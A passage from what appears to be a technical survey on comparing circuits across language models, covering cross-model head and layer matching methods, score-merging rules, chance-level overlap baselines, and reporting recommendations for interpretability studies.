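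Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the order of one model's prompts, so that the two models' activations no longer come from the same text, and repeating the entire search, including the choice of the best match. A real match should score higher than nearly all the shuffled results. With this correction, the reported tendency of larger models to become more similar largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but agreement between nearest neighbors remained. This supports Wolfram and Schein's choice of measure.

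Passing the shuffle test is still only weak evidence that two heads match. It rules out only that the heads are unrelated, and almost any two heads that process the same text will be related in some way. For example, both might respond to the topic of a prompt but use it for different purposes. The match would be more convincing if the best head also scored clearly higher than the others in its layer, and if disabling each of the matched heads had a similar effect.

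### Many-to-many layer maps

Instead of choosing one counterpart, a researcher can learn a weighted combination. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a small network called MATCHA to predict one model's activations at every layer from another's. It first computes a table of weights

α = softmax(Q K(X)ᵀ / √d)

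where X contains the source model's activations at the last token, with one row per layer. Q has a learned row for each target layer, K(X) has a row for each source layer, and d is the length of those rows. Row l of α gives the share that each source layer contributes to target layer l. A second step, the same for all layers, converts the mixture to the target model's width and coordinates. Because the weights depend on X, the layer match can change from prompt to prompt.

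They trained the network on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The table shows how often, on 300 new prompts, the predicted activation was closer to the target model's activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other prompt.

| Layer map | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
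| Relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Fixed weights from CKA | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The relative-depth row uses the same conversion step, so the gap comes from the choice of layers. MATCHA's advantage was largest between different families, where relative depth is least likely to fit. The advantage was small when the predicted activations had to do more than identify the prompt. When Sudakov and colleagues compared the five most likely next tokens, the overlap with the target model was only about 0.01 higher than with relative depth. A hallucination detector also transferred better between models with the learned map, clearly so from smaller to larger models but barely from larger to smaller ones.

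In the learned maps, deeper target layers mostly draw on deeper source layers, but each uses a band of neighboring source layers instead of a single counterpart. Keeping only the strongest source layer made the predictions much worse. The relative-depth row is a fairer comparison because it used one source layer from the start, whereas this test removed layers from a map that had learned to use many.

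The residual stream is a running sum, so neighboring layers hold much of the same content, and averaging them may give a better estimate. The band therefore doesn't necessarily mean that several layers of one model split the computation done by one layer in the other. Sudakov and colleagues' map also doesn't match a circuit's nodes, which are the components that write to the stream. A head-level version would have another problem, because a flexible map can predict a head's output from any source head that carries the same information, even if the source model uses that information differently.

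MATCHA can't show that a layer has no counterpart either, since the softmax makes every row of weights add up to 1. A poor match has to show up in the quality of the predictions. This seems to happen with Gemma, whose pairs had lower scores and less clear layer maps.

### A learned map between node scores

Activations can be similar for reasons unrelated to the task. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead matches nodes by their importance to a task. Its method, DFA, uses node importance scores from a small source model to predict which nodes matter in a larger target model.

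The nodes are query heads and whole MLP blocks. Llama-3 1B has 528 of them (16 layers of 32 heads and one MLP), the 3B model has 700 and the 8B model has 1,056. A node version of EAP or EAP-IG first scores every node of the source model on the task. If s is the list of these scores, the predicted scores for the target are

ŝ = sW

where W is the alignment matrix. It has a row for each source node and a column for each target node, so the map from the 1B to the 3B model has 369,600 entries. A sigmoid function then turns each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1:

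mⱼ = σ(ŝⱼ)

These numbers form a soft mask. The target model runs on the corrupted prompt, and each node j outputs a mixture of its clean and corrupted activations, with mⱼ as the clean share. The corrupted activation is the one the node computes during this run, so it already reflects the mixing at earlier nodes. Haider and colleagues used the same mixture to prune GPT-2 small and trained each mask value directly, whereas here the values depend on another model's scores.

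Training adjusts W to minimize

KL(clean predictions ‖ predictions with the mask) + λ × (average of mⱼ)

The first term rewards masks that restore the target's normal predictions. The second penalizes restoring too many nodes, since otherwise the mask could simply restore all of them. Training W requires many runs of the target model but not its node scores. Once W is trained, predicting the circuit for a new task takes one matrix multiplication.

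Shao and colleagues tested DFA on the six tasks that Li and Subramani later used for components and neurons, but with two-digit addition and subtraction in place of one arithmetic and one logic task. They ranked the target's nodes by predicted score and measured the area under Mueller and colleagues' faithfulness curve. For each held-out task, they trained W on the other five.

| Llama-3 1B to 3B | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC easy | ARC hard |
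|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Relative-depth map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learned map, source scores shuffled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Learned map, columns shuffled | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Learned map, task held out | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Direct scoring of the 3B model | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

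The repeated 0.25 is probably the score of a ranking that recovers nothing until the whole model is included. The two largest circuits in the benchmark contain 50 and 100 percent of the model, so the curve for such a ranking stays at 0 up to 50 percent and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

If so, direct scoring nearly failed on IOI, addition and subtraction, so beating it there is a modest achievement. The learned map still found useful nodes where direct scoring didn't, which is the most interesting result in the table. Shao and colleagues suggest that scoring methods give cleaner results on smaller models.

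"Held out" is also less strict than it sounds for four of the tasks. The training set for addition includes subtraction, and the set for the easy part of ARC includes the hard part. Only IOI and multiple choice had no closely related task in training. IOI scored 0.31, barely above the floor, and multiple choice scored 0.48 on a test set of just 50 questions.

### What the controls rule out

The relative-depth map gave each source layer's scores to the two nearest target layers. Its failure is consistent with Wolfram and Schein's result. A circuit of nodes depends on which of a layer's 24 heads matter, and the layer number may not indicate this even when the layers correspond well.

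Shuffling the source scores tests whether the map depends on the source model. Each target node's score is a weighted sum over all source nodes. If a column of W has large entries throughout, its target node will score high for almost any input, and the map becomes a fixed list of nodes that tend to matter. Li and Subramani found 17 such nodes in Llama-3.2-3B, which belonged to its circuits for all six of their tasks. The scores of 0.34 and 0.40 with shuffled input suggest that part of DFA's success comes from favoring nodes like these, though on multiple choice the gap between 0.27 and 0.48 is good evidence that the source scores contribute.

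For other pairs of models, shuffled scores sometimes beat the real ones. On IOI, the map from Llama-3 1B to 8B reached 0.56 with shuffled scores under one of the three scoring methods, and at best 0.43 with real scores. On multiple choice, the corresponding figures for the map from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 3B were 0.60 and 0.36. Either the results vary a lot by chance or the map has learned little about which source nodes correspond to which target nodes. Repeating the shuffle many times would help show which is true, and so would training one fixed mask on the other five tasks with no source model.

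Multiple-choice performance relative to direct scoring also fell for other pairs, based on the best of the three training setups for each.

| Source and target | Nodes | Learned map | Direct scoring | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting the random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 528 to 700 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 528 to 1,056 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
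| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 700 to 1,056 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 360 to 364 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 360 to 612 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 364 to 612 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the first ratio and conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap between models grows. For Llama, the learned map did about equally well each time, and the ratio fell because direct scoring worked much better on the 8B model. A difference in node count can't explain the Qwen results either, since the 0.5B and 1.5B models have almost the same number of nodes. Shao and colleagues didn't run the relative-depth control on Qwen.

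GPT-2 is a harder test for the learned map because direct scoring works very well on IOI in that family. Direct scoring reached 1.42 on GPT-2 medium, while the map from GPT-2 small reached no more than 0.25, even when W was trained on IOI. So far, the learned map has looked best where direct scoring is weak.

Replacing W with a more flexible map, a two-layer network, raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when training and testing used the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out tasks. Training W to reproduce the target's direct scores did worse than training it on the model's behavior.

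In all these experiments, the source and target models came from the same family, so they shared a tokenizer and a block design. The experiments therefore don't show whether a map from Llama to Qwen would work. DFA also maps only nodes, so two heads might correspond under W but receive input from unrelated components.

Even the node correspondence is hard to read from W. Every target node can depend on all the source nodes, and training constrains W only on the training score lists, so many different matrices could predict the same circuits. A large entry for a pair of heads therefore isn't enough to count them as a match when measuring the overlap of two circuits.

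Researchers could test any of these matching methods on cases with a known answer. If they shuffle the heads within each layer of a model and match the result to the original, the method should recover the shuffle. If they match a trained model to a randomly initialized one, the method should find no good matches, because the random model should have no learned roles. A method that does find good matches there would also find them between Llama and Qwen, even if those models had nothing in common.

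## Comparing the circuits found in two models

Suppose a researcher finds circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 5 percent of the edges in each model's graph. The first circuit has 1,625 edges and the second has 79,644. To compare them, the researcher has to reduce the two graphs to a common form, choose a score for each merged edge, and work out how much two unrelated circuits would overlap. Each step can create an apparent difference between the models or hide a real one.

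### Coarsening in two steps

The first step merges the query, key and value inputs of each head, so each sender has one edge to the head. The second step merges all heads in a layer into one attention block. A sequential model with L layers then has 2L + 2 nodes: the embedding, L attention blocks, L MLPs and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node, which gives (L + 1)(2L + 1) edges.

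| Form of the graph | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | 49 |
| One input per head | 11,611 | 543,281 | 47 |
| Whole attention and MLP blocks | 325 | 2,145 | 6.6 |

The Llama column starts from the ungrouped graph because an edge into a shared key feeds into four heads, and a researcher can't merge it into any one of them. The grouped graph also has 2,145 edges after the second step. A parallel model of GPT-2's shape has 313 edges after that step, because attention and the MLP in the same layer still have no edge between them.

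After the first step, the graph no longer shows how a sender affects a head. The sender might change where the head attends in one model and what it copies in the other, but both circuits would contain the same edge. We also can't tell which heads matter after the second step, because an edge between two attention blocks stands for 432 edges in GPT-2 (12 senders, 12 receivers and three inputs per receiver) and 3,072 in Llama, and a circuit might depend on only one of them.

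Neither step deals with depth, so GPT-2's block graph still has 26 nodes and Llama's has 66. A researcher could merge neighboring layers into a few stages, but the attention and MLP nodes of a stage would then feed each other in both directions, so the graph would no longer be acyclic. The merged graph could still summarize where a circuit's edges lie, but a search couldn't work through it from output to input.

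### Merging the scores

A merged edge needs one score in place of several. Researchers can add the original scores with their signs, add their absolute values, or take the largest absolute value. The three rules can rank the same edges in three different orders.

| Edge | Query, key and value scores | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, −0.40, 0 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
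| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.55, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |

Because first-order scores add up, the signed sum is exactly the EAP score for patching all the merged edges together. It is the natural choice for predicting the effect of cutting the coarse edge, but it can give an active connection a score near zero. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, layer 10 contains a head that raises the logit of the correct name and another that lowers it. Their scores partly cancel when the heads are merged into one block, so the block's edge to the output looks less important than either head's own edge.

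Summing absolute values avoids cancellation, but the total grows with the number of edges merged. Suppose every original score were independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An edge between two MLPs comes from a single original edge, so its score would typically be about 1. An edge between two attention blocks would typically score as follows.

| Rule | GPT-2 small, 432 edges merged | Llama-3.1-8B, 3,072 edges merged |
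|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 21 | 55 |
| Absolute sum | 345 | 2,451 |
| Maximum | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The absolute sum would make attention appear to dominate both models, and Llama more than GPT-2, even though the scores contain no information. Dividing by the number of merged edges corrects this but can hide one strong edge among thousands of weak ones. The maximum depends least on head count, but it ignores effects that many heads share. The signed sum, reported with the ratio of its magnitude to the absolute sum, seems the best default for comparing models with different numbers of heads. That ratio is 0.11 for edge A above because its positive and negative scores mostly canceled.

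Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used the absolute sum to merge edges between the same two components. They then scored each component by adding up the scores of the merged edges that touch it. This favors early layers. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP touches 421 of the original edges and the last touches 157, because each edge into a later head counts three times. The first MLP scored highest in GPT-2 by a wide margin, and its larger number of edges probably explains some of that margin.

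### How much overlap to expect by chance

Take two random circuits that each hold a fraction p of the same N edges. On average they share p²N edges, and together they contain 2pN − p²N, so their Jaccard overlap is about

p / (2 − p)

For p = 5 percent, the chance level is 0.026, so an overlap of 0.10 may sound small but would be about four times the chance level.

The chance level changes if the researcher picks the circuits first and coarsens them afterwards. The usual rule keeps a coarse edge if the circuit contains any of the original edges merged into it. When n edges merge into one, the probability of keeping the coarse edge is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is practically 1 for an edge between two attention blocks. The table shows the expected overlap of two random circuits that each contained 5 percent of the edges in the finest graph before coarsening.

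| Form of the graph after selection | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| One input per head | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Whole attention and MLP blocks | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Two circuits with nothing in common would look very similar at the block level if edges were selected before merging. Merging the scores first and then selecting 5 percent of the coarse edges is safer because it keeps the chance level near 0.026.

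A difference in size also limits how high the Jaccard overlap between two circuits can be. If one circuit lies entirely inside another ten times its size, the overlap is only 0.10. Punzo and colleagues found two circuits in Llama-3.2-3B for variants of one task, with 16,806 and 1,358 merged edges. The smaller shares 94 percent of its edges with the larger, yet the overlap is 0.075. When they enlarged the smaller circuit to match the size of the larger, the overlap rose to 0.45. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger one, alongside the Jaccard overlap, would prevent readers from mistaking a difference in size for a lack of shared edges.

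A random set of edges is also a lenient baseline. Search methods tend to select the same MLP blocks for every task, so a circuit for an unrelated task is a stricter baseline.

### Equal size or equal faithfulness

Researchers can compare circuits that contain the same share of each model's edges, or circuits that reach the same faithfulness. Punzo and colleagues compared circuits at the same faithfulness, using EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit in each of four models that reached 0.85. Their task uses pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a thing or event. They measured the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

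| Model | Edges in the graph | Edges in the circuit | Share of edges | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11,611 | 1,342 | 11.6% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46,326 | 4,992 | 10.8% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 238,323 | 16,806 | 7.1% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 689,599 | 12,017 | 1.7% | 56% |

(The graph sizes follow from the edge formula with one input per head.)

Punzo and colleagues describe Qwen's circuit as much smaller than the others and suggest that its size may make it more sensitive to changes in the data. It is the smallest as a share of the model's edges, but it has nine times as many edges as GPT-2's circuit and includes more than half of Qwen's components. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of heads, and Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads while Gemma has 272. A low share may therefore mean only that the model has many heads that do little for this task.

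The sizes are also approximate. The larger circuit sizes that Punzo and colleagues tested were at least a third apart from one size to the next, and Llama's circuit overshot the faithfulness target, reaching 0.92. The main analysis tested each model on prompts it had answered correctly. When the search was repeated on 3,076 pairs that all four models got right, three circuits kept their size and Qwen's shrank from 12,017 to 8,836 edges. Using the same prompts for every model removes one source of false differences, but here it changed little.

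The models looked more alike when compared at equal edge count. Removing the top 20 edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing the most damaging alternative set of 20 left it at 0.58 or higher. The first MLP was among the most important components in all four models. The removals are good evidence that each model depends on a small set of edges, but weak evidence that those edges are specific to animacy, because the controls were other sets of edges rather than other tasks. Cutting the first MLP off from the embedding would probably disrupt most tasks.

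A researcher who measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do, doesn't have to choose between the two rules. The researcher can plot faithfulness against size for each model and check whether a difference between the models holds at every size.

### Different edges, one mechanism

Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a faithful circuit without being faithful itself. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 99 of them, and the edge found only in the first circuit is the only one in either that brings in information about the prompt. Their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 0.98, but only the first circuit does the task.

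The reverse also happens. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC three times, each on newly sampled words.

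| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Same band, repeated | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

(The chance column applies the formula above to the average circuit size.)

Repeating the search on the same model, task and frequency band could give an overlap as low as 0.39. The circuits still reached 99 to 102 percent of their own accuracy when tested on one another's prompts. Changing the band lowered the overlap by another 0.01 to 0.03, a statistically reliable but tiny effect. In the four larger models, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

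Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits by adding them to the core common to all five conditions and measuring the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain on the band the edges came from. It therefore seems that these edges are interchangeable additions to the core and that each search happens to select a different set.

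To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on two rules, with the first token indicating which to use. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six models, disabling components confirmed that copying needed the later attention heads, while using the table needed the later MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes and 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

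This control makes the main result convincing, though two very different rules in a four-layer model are an easy case. Another of their tests provides less evidence. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and in the larger models the output followed the copied stream at least 94 percent of the time. This worked best in late layers, some at the very end of the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. The test therefore shows that answers have the same format in every band, but it provides little evidence about how the model reached them.

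These comparisons show that low overlap between two models' circuits is poor evidence that the models use different mechanisms, and that comparing two models requires repeated searches on each. If two searches on Pythia-1.4B have an overlap of only 0.39, an overlap of 0.35 with some other model would be nearly as high as anyone could expect. Because all these comparisons were within one model, they don't show that Llama and Qwen use the same mechanism when their circuits differ.

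The best test in the study also has no direct equivalent between architectures. Two Pythia circuits are subgraphs of the same model, so a researcher can run either one on any prompt. A researcher can't run a Llama circuit in Qwen, because Llama's edges don't exist there. A learned alignment can map node scores from one model to another, but so far researchers have tried this only within model families.

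### The replacement value, the test and the search method

The value that replaces removed activations can change the result as much as the choice of model does. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges found for only one band raised accuracy on that band by 0.76 when corrupted activations replaced everything outside the circuit. The gain was 0.14 with average activations and 0.004 with zeros, because almost no circuit worked with zeros. Researchers using different replacement values would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same edges matter.

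Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of testing a circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected edges. The looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, and they say most circuit studies use it. For the core common to all five conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. If two studies use different tests, their circuits aren't equally faithful even when they report the same score, and the gap may grow with model size.

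Different search methods also find different edges in the same model. In the Pythia models, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits matched for size had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. In Pythia-410M, ACDC's circuits reached 96 percent accuracy and EAP-IG's reached 9 percent. EAP-IG did well on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark used other tasks and a range of circuit sizes. The results are therefore compatible, and they show that the best method depends on the task.

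Pooling results from several models can also produce a misleading correlation. Across all five Pythia models, circuits that kept a larger share of their model's edges also had a larger share of edges common to every condition (correlation 0.96). Within a single model, the correlation averaged 0.01. Pooling circuits from Llama, Qwen and Gemma could produce a similar pattern that reflects only differences between the graphs.

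### Numerical comparison in six models

Some studies compare which heads matter, or where in the network the important edges lie, instead of measuring edge overlap. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026, Association for Computational Linguistics student workshop) compared six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six answered correctly at least 98 percent of the time. The corrupted prompt swaps the two numbers, which reverses the answer. The researchers restored the clean output of one head at a time at the last position and measured the effect on the same scale as faithfulness, with 0 for no change and 1 if the head fully restores the clean logit difference.

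| Model | Strongest head (layer.head) | Relative depth | Effect | Next strongest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

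Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads write the "greater than" signal, while Llama and Gemma spread the work over many heads. The table supports this for Gemma, where no head has much effect, but not for Llama. Llama's top head has a larger effect than Qwen2.5-7B's, and it stands out more from the next head than the top head of any Qwen model does.

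Their other evidence comes from plots of the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" separate only after the layer that contains the strongest head. In Llama they separate by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they begin to separate at layer 18, seven layers before its strongest head. This suggests that the heads in Llama and Gemma pass on a signal that already exists. But these plots wouldn't show a signal in a direction along which the stream varies less, so Qwen could have an early signal too. A classifier trained on the whole stream would be a fairer test.

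Tokenization may also explain part of Llama's result. Qwen and Gemma split four-digit numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 encodes the first three digits as one token. Llama therefore has fewer tokens to combine before it can compare the numbers, and this alone might make its signal appear earlier.

The researchers traced edges between heads only in the Qwen models, because Llama and Gemma had no clear heads to trace from. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 12 of layer 20 feeds both of the strongest heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 9 of layer 15 does the same, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15. The strongest edge reported for Qwen3-4B is only 0.02, but this may be too low because the edge table lists head 6 of layer 22, whereas patching had identified head 5. The study therefore compares circuits within the Qwen family but only important heads across families.

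### Judge circuits by relative depth

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how two Gemma 3 models, two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B rate text from 1 to 5. The models did five rating tasks, including grammar, similarity of meaning and helpfulness. For each model and task, the researchers ranked edges with a version of PEAP and kept the top 200. For edges between tokens, their version scores only the values that heads move, so it leaves out the query and key edges that Haklay and colleagues include.

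One study measures how much the circuits for two tasks overlap inside each model and then compares those overlaps across models, without matching any node in one model to a node in another. It divides each model's layers into ten bins by relative depth, so a bin covers about three layers of Qwen2.5-7B and about five of Gemma-3-12B. It counts each edge once at its sender's layer and once at its receiver's, and computes the overlap between tasks separately for each bin.

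The profiles look similar, with overlap between rating tasks rising above the random level by the middle layers and staying above it to the end. Feldhus and colleagues interpret this as a shared evaluation stage, followed in the last layers by components that turn the judgment into a number or a word.

Feldhus and colleagues also measured the upper limit on overlap by splitting each task's prompts in half and comparing the circuits from the two halves. For the top 100 edges on grammar, the halves had an overlap of 0.76 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 in Gemma-3-27B. One would therefore expect lower overlap between tasks in the larger Gemma model even if its tasks shared just as much as Qwen's. They attribute the low limit to redundant pathways in larger models. Noisier scores could also produce it, and a fixed budget of 200 edges is a smaller share of a larger graph.

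Rewording the prompt's instruction changed the circuits about as much as using different examples did. Renaming labels such as "Sentence" and "Premise" lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. In one case, the circuits found in Qwen2.5-7B with the original and reworded prompts for the same task had an overlap of 0.18 among the top 50 edges. Two models could therefore seem to differ only because they were tested with different templates. The search method mattered even more. On the same ten prompt pairs, the top 200 edges from PEAP and ACDC had an overlap of only 0.02 to 0.03, still several times the chance level.

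The shared components behaved differently in models with similar depth profiles, so a similar profile is only weak evidence of a common mechanism. The researchers recorded these components' activations on a prompt that the model rated highly and inserted them into a prompt with a negative yes-or-no or category answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the answer to the positive one on at least 99 percent of pairs for entailment, similarity and helpfulness. In Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 4, 50 and 8 percent, respectively. Disabling the shared components also cut Gemma-3-12B's score on a medical knowledge test from 79 to 18 percent, while disabling the same number of random components of the same kind cut it to 56 percent. In the other four models, disabling the shared components did less damage than disabling random ones.

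### Comparing algorithms

Describing circuits by their algorithm is useful because the description can stay the same while the heads and edges change. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in Pythia models swapped roles during training while the steps for IOI stayed the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in edges. The previous-token and induction heads that carry out copying were mostly in the core that all conditions share. The edges that varied from run to run came disproportionately from heads with diffuse attention or attention fixed on the first token.

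An algorithm can also be described without mentioning grouped keys, gates or layer numbers. For example, "find the repeated name, then copy the other one" could describe a circuit in GPT-2, Llama or even Mamba, which has no attention heads.

Such a description may fit any model that does the task. The first digits differ in eight out of nine random pairs of four-digit numbers, and when they differ, they alone determine the answer, so a model that ignored them couldn't be 98 percent accurate. Bhardia and colleagues found that patching at the first digit of either number measurably shifted the logits in all six models, and they conclude that sensitivity to this digit is common to all of them. This sensitivity follows from the task, so finding it shows almost nothing about how the models work out the answer.

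In the common pattern that Punzo and colleagues report, information about the verb is present early, and later MLPs turn it into a preference for people or things. This pattern has the same weakness, because the verb is the only word that differs between the two prompts, so the computation in any model has to start there and end at the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite an exhaustive study of small networks trained on Boolean functions, in which many different algorithms passed the usual causal tests for the same network.

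Given this objection, a description of an algorithm needs to rule out some behavior. For number comparison, one possible algorithm compares digits from left to right and stops at the first difference. Another turns each number into a rough magnitude and compares the two. Take the pair 1923 and 1987. If a model uses the first algorithm, the third digit should decide the answer and changing the last digit should have no effect. If it uses the second, any change in the difference between the numbers should shift the model's confidence, even if the answer stays the same. If Qwen fits one prediction and Gemma the other, the researcher has found a difference between their algorithms. If both fit the same prediction, that is evidence of a shared algorithm, because either model could have failed to fit it. Including a model built to use the other algorithm, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with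 their two rules, would show whether the test can distinguish the two.

### Comparing graph motifs

Counting motifs is a way to compare structure without matching nodes. A motif is a small pattern of connections, such as a chain from u to v to w, a triangle with an extra edge from u straight to w, or a branch from one sender to two receivers. Biologists use motif counts to compare networks of genes. For circuits, the researcher counts each pattern and computes

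z = (count in the circuit − average count in random circuits) / standard deviation in random circuits

The resulting list of z-scores doesn't depend on head numbers or layer numbers, so it can describe GPT-2 and Llama on the same scale.

Each model's random circuits have to come from its own graph. In GPT-2's block graph, any three of the 26 nodes form a triangle, so there are 2,600 triangles. A model of the same shape with parallel blocks, which Pythia uses, has 2,312, because no triangle can contain both the attention block and the MLP of the same layer. If the random circuits for Pythia came from GPT-2's graph, Pythia's own circuits would seem to have unusually few triangles.

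Bhardia and colleagues found that one head feeds the two strongest heads in each of their two smallest Qwen models, and they treat this branch as evidence of a common circuit. A random circuit with 5 percent of GPT-2's edges, drawn with one input per head, would contain about 1,460 branches. Against this baseline, finding one branch in each model is unremarkable unless its edges are unusually strong, as they may be here.

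Labels make motifs more informative. They can identify a plain two-node edge as a previous-token head feeding the *key* of a later head, which is the standard first half of induction. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a pattern of this kind in Pythia's weights and found that heads with the induction pattern had stronger key connections from earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. A researcher could repeat this comparison in Llama without matching individual heads between the two models. The comparison requires separate key inputs, so it has to happen before the first coarsening step.

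Motifs don't capture what the nodes compute, so circuits for addition and IOI could have the same profile. The search method also affects the profile. ACDC and EAP, for example, handle disconnected edges differently, which changes the number of chains. A similarity between two models is therefore more informative if circuits for other tasks in those models have clearly different profiles.

### What a comparison should report

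Some graph choices follow from the architecture. For GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, a report could state them like this.

| Choice | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Block form | Sequential | Sequential |
| Query, key and value inputs per layer | 36 | 96 ungrouped, 48 grouped |
| MLP | Plain, one node and one input | Gated, one node and one input |
| Position | In the source node, with edges | Inside each head |
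| Normalization | LayerNorm before each read | RMSNorm before each read |
| Edges before coarsening | 32,491 | 1,592,881 ungrouped, 805,681 grouped |

The edge total is the most useful single figure, because a reader can recompute it from the numbers of layers and heads and catch a missing or invented set of edges. The report should also state the choices that the researcher made:

- The prompts, the token spans, the corrupted versions and the values that replaced removed activations.
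- The scoring method, the rule for merging scores, and whether merging came before or after selection.
- Each circuit's size as a count and as a share of its graph, with its faithfulness and whether the test kept only the selected edges.
- The rule for matching nodes or layers, including what happened to those without a counterpart.
- The overlap between models beside three others: random circuits of the same sizes, repeated searches on one model, and circuits for an unrelated task.
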